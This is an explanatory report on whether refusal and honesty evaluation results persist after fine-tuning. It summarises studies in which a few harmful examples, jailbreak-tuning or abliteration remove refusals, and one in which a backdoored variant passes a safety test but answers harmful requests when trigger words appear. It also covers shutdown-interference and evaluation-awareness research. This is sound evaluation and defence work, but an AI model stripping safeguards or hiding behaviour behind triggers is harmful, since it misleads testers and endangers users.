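# Do evaluation results still hold after adversarial fine-tuning?

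## Evaluations, fine-tuning and modified versions of a model

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Developers and outside researchers test these models with behavioural evaluations. They give a model a fixed set of prompts and count how often it refuses a harmful request, tells the truth, or misbehaves in some defined way. The result is usually a rate, such as a 97% refusal rate.

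People also modify models after the test. The most common method is fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training on new examples. The model that the evaluators tested is the original model, and a model made by changing its weights is a variant. Most fine-tuning is benign, such as when a company wants a model that handles its customers' questions or writes in its house style. Adversarial fine-tuning aims to overturn a behaviour that the developer trained into the model. A published rate describes the original model, and how much of it carries over to variants of either kind is unknown until someone tests them.

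### How a test becomes a rate

Refusal is the simplest case. Testers send the model requests that it should refuse. Most systems choose each token partly at random, so the model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Careful testers therefore sample several responses to each request. A judge then labels every response. The judge may be a list of stock refusal phrases, a small classifier, or a second language model following written instructions. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the judge counts as refused. Papers on attacks usually report the remaining share, called the attack success rate.

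The method used to judge a model's responses can substantially change an evaluation's result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Vicuna-7B, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in their plain wording. The share of requests counted as answered was 30% using a phrase list, 4% using a classifier trained on human preferences, and 24% using a language model with a scoring guide.

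The number of tries per request also affects the result. With one try per request, Llama 2-7B, another small open model, answered none of the 50 requests according to any of the judges. Nguyen and colleagues then sent it each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting and counted a request as answered if any response passed. The rate rose to 100% according to the phrase list and 50% according to the language-model judge. If a model answers a request with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one answer in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent or off the subject, and more tries also give the judge more chances to pass a response by mistake. A difference between a variant and its original may therefore come from the procedure unless both are measured with the same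 prompts, number of tries and judge.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score for the problem that a response can avoid refusing and still be useless. Their test has 313 prompts in six categories, all of which the leading models of the time refused and all of which have checkable answers. The judge, a language model, marks whether the response is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score for one response is

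$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0, as does a rambling response with the lowest ratings for specificity and convincingness. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. To check the judge, Souly and colleagues had five hired labellers rate 1,361 responses. Compared with the labellers' ratings, matching refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the same 0 to 1 scale, and the StrongREJECT judge overstated it by only 0.01. The responses came from four models, including Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral that someone had trained further to undo its safety training. Souly and colleagues added Dolphin because the other three models gave too few harmful answers, so the check covered one adversarial variant as well as ordinary models.

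The StrongREJECT score combines willingness and ability, so a variant that has stopped refusing but lost most of its competence may score low. A cruder judge may wrongly give a high rate to a model that is merely garbled. Researchers therefore also run a general ability test, commonly MMLU-Pro. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes it as a multiple-choice exam with over 12,000 questions in 14 academic fields. Each question has up to ten options, compared with four in the older MMLU exam, so guessing earns about 10% instead of 25%. The questions also require more reasoning than those in MMLU. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that rewording the prompt in 24 ways moved scores by about 2%, compared with 4–5% on the older exam.

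*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well open models withstand modification, uses the two measures together. It counts a modification as successful only if harmful answering rises while the MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than a tenth of its starting value, say from 40% to 36%. This utility limit is reasonable but imprecise, because the toolkit uses only 560 of the questions to save computing time, and a score of 40% on 560 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. MMLU-Pro tracks other abilities fairly well. When it fell by a tenth or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by as much in 79–89% of cases. Safety scores agree less closely. Increases in the StrongREJECT score had correlations of between 0.54 and 0.71 with increases on three other tests of harmful answering, so how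 harmful a variant appears depends somewhat on which test its evaluators chose.

Evaluating honesty needs a different design, because a model may say something false out of ignorance. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made so that someone will accept it. They treat the model as believing an answer if it gives that answer consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. For each of 1,500 examples, they send one prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a request for a favourable press statement. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect yes-or-no questions. A language-model judge extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the neutral one.

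Among early-2025 models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45%. The honesty rate is one minus that share, so evasive replies count as honest, and a variant that had only learned to evade questions would score higher. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The automated judge adds further uncertainty, since its results matched hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. Still, the design suits comparisons between a model and its variants, because fine-tuning that teaches a model false facts lowers its accuracy score, while fine-tuning that leads it to contradict its own neutral answers lowers its honesty score.

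### Making a model and changing one

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of text. The pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and the European Open Source AI Index calls it a text prediction engine. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to act as an assistant, which includes declining some requests. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, today's leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters (also called weights) and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, while post-training uses far smaller datasets on narrower subjects.

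The behaviours that safety evaluations measure seem to depend a lot on fine-tuning, the smaller stage of training. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those with more training computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). They infer that honesty depends more on design choices and fine-tuning than on scale. If a behaviour came from a modest amount of training, a modest amount more could plausibly remove it.

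Many fine-tuners use the supervised method. They supply prompts paired with the responses they want, and the training process, in Google Cloud's description, adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the model's predictions and those responses. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the variant uses

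$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as $W$, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling number. The saving comes from the thinness. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) works through one table in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model: it has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, about 45 million weights, and a LoRA addition of width four needs 60,416. Fully fine-tuning that model takes about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory. LoRA takes about 23, which fits on a single consumer graphics card.

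LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning, but its effect need not be weaker. Google Cloud states in *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* that full fine-tuning has higher potential quality, but Thinking Machines found that well-configured LoRA learned just as well on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded the capacity of the added tables. These tables are stored in a small separate file called an adapter, so one server can hold a single copy of the original model with many adapters and run many variants at once.

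This machinery is the same in benign and adversarial fine-tuning, which differ in the examples used and what the person wants from them. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapting a model for a harmless job unintentionally weakens its safeguards. They define tampering as any change to a model's weights or internal activations, including changes that involve no training. On 31 August 2026, a start-up called Abliteration released a variant of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose developer had published the weights earlier that month. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the firm says it removed the model's refusals by a direct mathematical edit and kept its reasoning and programming ability.

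### Fine-tuning through a provider or on one's own copy

What a person can do to a model depends on who holds the weights. Some companies keep them and sell fine-tuning as a service. With Google's Gemini models, for example, the customer uploads examples, Google runs the training, and the customer gets access to the variant without receiving its weights. The provider can screen the examples, test the result and withdraw it. Hossain and colleagues note that screening can fail, because people can craft harmless-looking training data that gets past the filter. A provider can also close the service, as OpenAI is doing with its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start there since May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new variants there from 6 January 2027. Their existing variants will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying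 models.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Anyone with a copy can privately train the model on any data and share the result. The developer cannot supervise that fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release.

There are many variants of models with published weights. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing models, counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March. By August its count was 151,448, with 180 to 210 more added each day, according to Constellation Research. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported that Alibaba's own total that month was over 300,000. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since Hugging Face's March figure passed 200,000 when it included every model tagged with the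 Qwen name. Some derivatives are not made by fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) also counts merged models and quantised ones, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Even a much less famous model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 to one IBM model.

Some modified models are made to undo safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that over 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 carried tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". These tags describe what the makers say they did and don't measure how well it worked.

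### Who needs the prediction

Hossain and colleagues observe that safety testing often covers only the original model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so an average over likely variants is of little use before release. The developer needs to estimate how much harmful help a capable and determined person could get, in the worst case, by modifying the model while keeping it good enough to be worth using. A developer that offers only a fine-tuning service can instead evaluate the variants its customers are likely to make, and can keep testing them.

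A company adapting a model for its own product cares about one variant and can test it directly. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an option, in preview, to run an evaluation automatically when a tuning job ends. The original model's results mainly help the company decide what to re-test. If it knew that a measured property stays close to its original value across variants like its own, it could skip that test and spend the effort on properties that change.

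Regulators have to decide which models a test result covers. Under a voluntary American framework of August 2026, the main developers submit new models for safety checks before public release. Open models fall outside it, 商傳媒 reported, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. To extend such checks to open models, a regulator would need to know whether a result for the published weights supports any conclusion about the versions people later run, or whether the check must include attempts to modify the model.

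## Stable regularities and overturnable frequencies

A refusal rate measures how often one model refused prompts in one set. People usually take it to describe how the model tends to behave, which is a larger claim. A developer or regulator who applies the rate to variants of the model makes an even larger claim, about models that may not exist yet.

### Tendencies as dispositions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that evaluators should be measuring dispositions. A disposition is a stable feature of a system that consists in what it would do under given conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough. For an AI system, they write a disposition as the function

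$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$ given the circumstances $\pi$ and the relevant properties of the system $\theta$. In a language model those properties depend on the weights. To measure the function, evaluators hold the system fixed, vary the circumstances, and record how often the behaviour occurs at each setting.

Voudouris and colleagues sketch how this would work for arithmetic and for disallowed advice. For arithmetic, testers would vary the number of steps in a problem, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. They might then report the largest number of steps at which the model still usually answers correctly. For disallowed advice, they would vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the need appears, and whether anything suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. A disposition is a capability if it depends on the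 difficulty of the task, and a propensity, as refusal and honesty are, if it depends on the incentives in the situation.

A measured rate is an average of this function over the prompts in a test. If $d(\pi)$ is the share of the test with circumstances $\pi$, the rate is

$$r_d(\theta) = \sum_{\pi} d(\pi)\, p(v \mid \pi, \theta).$$

Two models with the same average refusal rate can behave differently when users change their wording. Suppose ten of 100 harmful requests include a professional excuse. One model answers a tenth of the requests whatever their wording, while another answers only the ten that include the excuse, so both refuse 90%. If users discover the excuse and start adding it to every request, the first model will still refuse 90%, but the second will refuse almost none.

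Voudouris and colleagues add that a disposition requires more than a statistical regularity, because properties of the system and of the circumstances must together cause the behaviour. They imagine someone with no theory of heat who tests a cup of tea with eight indicators, among them tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, and the tester concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the figure depends on which indicators were available and gives no basis for predictions outside the range tested. They regard a typical benchmark score as the same kind of number. To meet their requirement, evaluators need evidence that changing the circumstance changes the behaviour, but they don't need to know the mechanism.

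Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) set a weaker requirement in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They define a character trait as a score computed from a set of prompts and responses, and a model exhibits the trait consistently to the extent that repeated samples stay close to that score. A regularity with no known cause qualifies, but only for the kind of prompts on which they measured it. This restriction matters because earlier answers in a conversation can affect later ones. They filled the start of a conversation with answers of varying harmfulness or truthfulness, and then measured the answers that followed. GPT-4's harmfulness stayed about the same whatever came before, but after a long run of false answers it tended to give false answers too.

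Knowing the cause of a behaviour helps predict what a model will do in other situations, because different causes lead to different behaviour there. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. The model may have little tendency to preserve itself, or little tendency to interfere with any procedure people have set up. Either would explain the low rate, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown.

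Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to measure such causes on a large scale. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing it. They then varied 12 features independently, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether its values conflicted with those of the people involved, and the date on which the scenario took place. After collecting 628,653 samples from 23 models, they fitted a logistic regression, which can be written as

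$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the unsanctioned behaviour, $F_i$ is the setting of feature $i$, and $b$ is a baseline for the model and scenario. Each $c_i$ determines how much feature $i$ multiplies the odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate from about 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

The absolute rates in this experiment mean little, because the first versions of the scenarios usually produced no misbehaviour and the researchers changed them until some appeared. The relative effects are more informative. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict of values clearly changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, the rate rose. Irrelevant filler text had no consistent effect. It increased the behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's.

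An effect that recurs across separately trained models is more likely to survive fine-tuning than a bare frequency. But the experiment cannot show that it does survive, because all 23 models were developers' own releases and none was a variant trained to reverse the effect.

### The same model in new circumstances

A measured rate can change because the mix of prompts changes or because someone changes the model. Prediction is easier when the weights stay fixed, which is the case Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. A second model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing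 each kind was the forecast for its rate after release. Once the new model was in use, the same grader graded real conversations with it.

This design also removes many of the cues that reveal a test. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

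The forecasts were better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real results. They compared these forecasts with a baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average.

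Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The weights were the same in the test and in deployment, so a change of circumstances alone can make a forecast badly wrong.

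The simplest forecast, which assumes that a new model will have the same rates as the old one, is also relevant to variants. It did well because nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Others changed much more. Hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 cases per 100,000 replies, and extremist content from 0.8 to 4.6. Rates can therefore stay similar between related models in ordinary development, but copying the old rates doesn't show which ones will change. Adversarial fine-tuning is a harder case, because someone has chosen the training to change a particular rate.

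### What 500 refusals establish

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 500 independent samples. If its true probability of giving one is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006.$$

The bound is about 0.6%, because if the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 500 would occur less than 5% of the time. This bound applies to that model and sampling procedure, on the kind of prompts the testers drew from. Ten tries on each of 50 prompts would support a weaker bound, because repeated tries on one prompt tend to give similar results and so add less information about other prompts.

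Even for a fixed model, a clean result does not rule out rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour used about 700,000 replies and assumed that the auditors would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the search could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than roughly 0.003% of replies.

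Suppose someone fine-tunes the model, changing it from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and the probability of a harmful answer from $p$ to some unknown $p'$. None of the 500 samples came from the new model, so on their own they are consistent with any $p'$ from 0 to 1. Testing the original model more thoroughly does not help, because even 50,000 samples with no harmful answers would lower only the original's upper bound, to about 0.006%, and leave the fine-tuned model's at 100%.

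Inferring $p'$ from $p$ requires a further premise about how far this kind of training moves the rate. Knowing that the training was brief or cheap is not enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to advanced models, reviews earlier experiments and concludes that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove safety training.

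The causal account of dispositions does not supply the missing premise either. Voudouris and colleagues leave the system's internal workings out of the measurement, which is reasonable while the system stays the same. But to predict how a variant will behave, evaluators need to know something about which internal properties the behaviour depends on and how the training affects them. Without that knowledge, they have to make variants and test them.

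### Defining persistence

A measured property persists if it stays within a stated tolerance across a stated set of variants. Testing such a claim requires specifying the property, the variants, the utility limit and the tolerance.

The same kind of training can change one property of a model and leave another unchanged, so the choice of property matters. Ward and colleagues found that chat fine-tuning raised Llama and Mixtral models' scores on a test of helpful and harmless intentions. Instruction fine-tuning did not change the accuracy or logical coherence of a small Mistral model's answers on a separate test.

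The set of variants depends on the training data, the method and the budget. With an unlimited budget, someone could train an entirely new model starting from the old weights, and almost any property of the original could be lost. Saying that a property "survives fine-tuning" therefore means little without a stated amount of fine-tuning.

A limit on utility loss, such as the tenth that Hossain and colleagues allow, can exclude too many variants. One that has become much worse at law and history might still give dangerous help in chemistry.

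The tolerance has to be larger than the noise in the measurement. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports tests of 150 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) fine-tuned from two original models. Harmfulness scores differed even between models fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different random seeds. A very small tolerance would therefore count chance differences as failures, while a very large one would let almost any property pass.

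Let $h(\theta)$ be the original model's rate of harmful answers, $\mathcal{V}$ the set of variants within the utility limit, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. The rate persists on average if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim D}\,[h(\theta')] - h(\theta) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ assigns a weight to each variant in $\mathcal{V}$. It persists in the worst case if

$$\max_{\theta' \in \mathcal{V}} h(\theta') - h(\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

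These conditions count only increases in harmful answers, since a decrease does not threaten safety. Other properties can go wrong in either direction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), for example, uses a scale from −3 to +3, and a claim of persistence on such a scale would use the absolute difference.

A result that persists in the worst case also persists on average, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the original model answers 2% of harmful requests and has 1,000 fine-tuned variants. The 990 variants from ordinary fine-tuning each answer 4%, and the ten from adversarial fine-tuning each answer 90%. The average across variants is 4.86%, an increase of 2.86 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, the rate persists on average but not in the worst case, where it rises by 88 points.

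The average also depends on how much each variant counts. The calculation above counts them equally, but people with harmful requests are likely to seek out variants that answer them. If the ten adversarial variants received half of all harmful requests, the average across requests would be 47%. A company choosing at random among ordinary variants and a regulator concerned with total harm could both use an average and reach opposite conclusions.

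Published results show a similar contrast, though for different models and measures. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate across five model families and four tasks from 32.21% to 39.91%. This 7.7-point rise is within a tolerance of ten points but exceeds one of five. Hossain and colleagues looked for the worst case among nine kinds of tampering. For each of the 21 open models they tested, at least one kind produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within their utility limit.

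The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. A single variant can refute the claim that a result holds in the worst case, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim, because there may be a more harmful variant that researchers missed. A claim about the average requires a representative sample of the variants that people make or use. Such a sample is hard to get because, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, no mechanism exists for evaluating derivatives of an open model before people use them.

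### Whether a variant is simply another system

One could object that a variant's behaviour cannot refute claims about the original, because the variant is a different system. Voudouris and colleagues insist that evaluators define which system they are measuring. A fragile glass remains fragile inside a protective box, and a model behind a content filter keeps its own dispositions even if the combined product never shows them. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model by its architecture and weights. On their view, the models before and after fine-tuning are different models.

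The objection is correct about the original model's measured rate. If the model refused 97% of the requests in a test, that remains true after someone makes a variant that refuses none. But a claim that the rate persists after fine-tuning is about the variants, so their behaviour can refute it. The objection therefore defends the original result only if that result isn't claimed to cover modified versions.

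A variant can also provide evidence about the original. Hitting a glass turns it into a heap of shards, which is a different object in any ordinary sense. The shards are still evidence that the glass was fragile, because fragility concerns what a blow would do to it. Training can take the place of the blow. If $T_B(\theta)$ is the variant that results from a training run with budget $B$, evaluators can hold the original fixed, vary $B$, and measure

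$$p(v \mid \pi, T_B(\theta)).$$

The resulting curve describes how the original model responds to increasingly strong training. Tamper resistance is a disposition to respond in a certain way, and the original model has it before any of this training, just as a glass is fragile before it breaks.

Harding and Sharadin hold that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tries". They use the word in a deliberately thin sense, so that a model is trying to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output. One test is whether the answer changes when a number is changed but stays the same when the question is reworded. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training, mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and has little effect on how well it would do if it tried.

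On this account, a low rate of harmful answers may hide a capability that the original model still has. Harding and Sharadin say that being able to fine-tune a model to do something with very little compute is indirect evidence that it could already do it. They suggest that the amount of compute required might measure how hard the capability is to bring out. The inference weakens as that amount grows, because longer training can teach a skill that the original model lacked. They see the difference between fine-tuning a model and training one as a matter of degree, so there is no natural point at which the evidence stops counting.

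The inference also covers only capability. A variant that answers 90% of harmful requests after brief training suggests that the original had much of the relevant knowledge, but not that it would have given it to users. The 2% rate may have accurately measured how often the original answered such requests.

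## Refusal rates after harmful fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a handful of training examples could undo a chatbot's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and a downloaded copy of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They sent each variant 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses rated 5. The rates before and after training were as follows.

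| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 on obedience, none harmful (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, everyday instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, everyday instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of those examples appeared in the test, so the variants had learned more than how to answer ten particular requests. Developers use thousands or millions of examples in safety training, and Qi and colleagues inferred from the contrast with ten that safety training changes a model only near the surface. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the change can be reversed with little data and money, because they measured what the models wrote and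 not what had changed inside them.

Qi and colleagues used the obedience examples to test whether a provider could stop such attacks by screening the training data. In these ten conversations, the model took on an identity that puts following instructions first, and the instructions were harmless. None of the screening tools they tried flagged the examples, and OpenAI's own screening also let the openly harmful examples through. The original models usually kept refusing harmful requests when given the same identity in a prompt, so the training weakened the refusals. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publishing them, so the results apply to the service as it stood in 2023.

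Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind a company might use to make a model more helpful. Training on them raised the harmfulness rate in every case, though much less than training on the adversarial examples did. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where refusals weakened most, so a company that checked only the average could miss a large change in one of them.

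GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate ranges from 0% to 5.5% in the table because each experiment used a different system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after each training run, so the prompt cannot explain the increases.

They also trained a variant of GPT-3.5 Turbo to pass a safety test by refusing harmful requests unless three trigger words appeared. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test, close to the original model's 1.8%, but rose to 63.3% when they added the trigger words to each request. Even testing a fine-tuned variant directly can therefore miss harmful behavior if its maker knows of a trigger that the tester doesn't.

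### Newer models and jailbreak-tuning

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are several generations old, and developers have put a lot of work into safety training since. In 2025, researchers from the AI security non-profit FAR.AI and elsewhere tested newer models from several major companies. Some had published weights, and others were available only through fine-tuning services that screened customers' data.

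*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) tests a method that combines fine-tuning with jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreak-tuning puts such wording into the training examples, and the model learns to comply with requests worded this way. The most effective version uses competing objectives, wording that sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. It consistently produced near-maximum harmfulness scores across models from different companies.

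Jailbreaks that were more severe as prompts also tended to be more severe when used in training. If that relationship is reliable, a developer could get some warning about fine-tuning attacks from ordinary prompt testing, which takes far fewer resources. The warning would be incomplete because some attacks work only through training. For example, a trigger phrase like the one Qi and colleagues used has no effect on a model that hasn't been trained to respond to it.

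Murphy and colleagues conclude that refusal safeguards in fine-tunable models are "illusory". This fairly describes the protection against a customer who can train the model, but it is too strong for a user who can only send prompts, because the original model refuses most of that user's harmful requests.

### Searching for the worst case

A failed attack does not prove that a safeguard holds. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that the harmful behaviour testers find with one set of prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce, and proposes tampering with the model as an additional test. Tampering can also miss harmful behaviour, since a model may withstand one training run only because the settings were poor.

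TamperBench, a toolkit that Hossain and colleagues released in 2026, searches for effective attack settings separately for each model. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary releases: eight from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, six from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Mistral. These were eight pairs, each made up of a pretrained model and its post-trained version. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had modified to make their safeguards harder to remove.

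The toolkit applies nine kinds of tampering:

- Two are benign and continue the model's training on ordinary text from books, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA.
- Two train the model on harmful requests and answers, again with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.
- One trains it on harmful examples in French.
- Three are versions of jailbreak-tuning, based on competing objectives, a hidden trigger (or backdoor) and a particular style of wording.
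- One leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activations while it is running.

Murphy and colleagues mixed a small share of harmful examples into harmless data, as a customer would to get past a provider's screening. Hossain and colleagues used only harmful examples, because nobody screens what people do with their own copy of a model.

For every combination of a model and a kind of fine-tuning, a search program tried 40 settings. The settings included the length of the training and the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the program used the results of earlier tries to choose later ones. With eight kinds of fine-tuning and 21 models, that makes 6,720 training runs. Hossain and colleagues measured each variant's StrongREJECT score and MMLU-Pro accuracy, and reported the most harmful variant within their utility limit of a tenth. If $\theta$ is the original model,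 $\theta_{a,s}$ the variant that attack $a$ produces with settings $s$, $h$ the StrongREJECT score and $u$ the MMLU-Pro accuracy, the worst case for a model is

$$\hat{h}_{\max} = \max_{a,\,s}\; h(\theta_{a,s}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(\theta_{a,s}) \ge 0.9\,u(\theta).$$

This estimate may be too low, because a better attack or a longer search could find a more harmful variant. It may also be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance. If all 40 settings produced equally harmful variants and each score had an independent random error of 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.04 above the true value on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, since all the variants answered the same requests and their errors would be partly correlated. Still, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

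### Results for the 21 models

The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model, including the five with added protection. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. A score of 0.88 could mean that the fine-tuned variant answered 88% of the requests with top ratings and refused the rest, or that it answered all of them a little less specifically or convincingly. Either way, most of the refusals are gone, and a claim that the original model's low score persists in the worst case would fail at any reasonable tolerance.

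Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but the other kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced scores nearly as high.

| Kind of harmful fine-tuning | Mean StrongREJECT score across models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Training in French | 0.76 |
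| Jailbreak-tuning, style of wording | 0.76 |

Plain LoRA training on harmful examples came within 0.03 of the best method. This matters for estimating risk because a person could remove most of a model's refusals without knowing about jailbreak-tuning. Full fine-tuning averaged only 0.01 higher than LoRA, which takes less compute. With differences this small, the ranking of methods matters little, which is useful because FAR.AI helped develop both jailbreak-tuning and TamperBench. The French result fits earlier research suggesting that a model's safeguards in different languages share an internal basis, so training in one language can weaken them in others.

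Benign fine-tuning had a much smaller effect. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 across the two benign methods, compared with 0.85 across the malicious ones. Even 0.35 probably overstates what an ordinary developer should expect, because Hossain and colleagues chose the settings that made the model most harmful, as they did for the malicious methods, whereas a developer would choose the settings that gave the best task performance. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings when they trained Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, so their increases of 12 to 16 percentage points are closer to ordinary practice, though for an older model.

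The attack on activations raised harmfulness only mildly in the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues tried just one configuration because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run, so the small increase may partly reflect the lack of a search for stronger ones. The attack also leaves the weights unchanged, so it creates no model variant and provides little evidence about how well evaluation results hold after fine-tuning.

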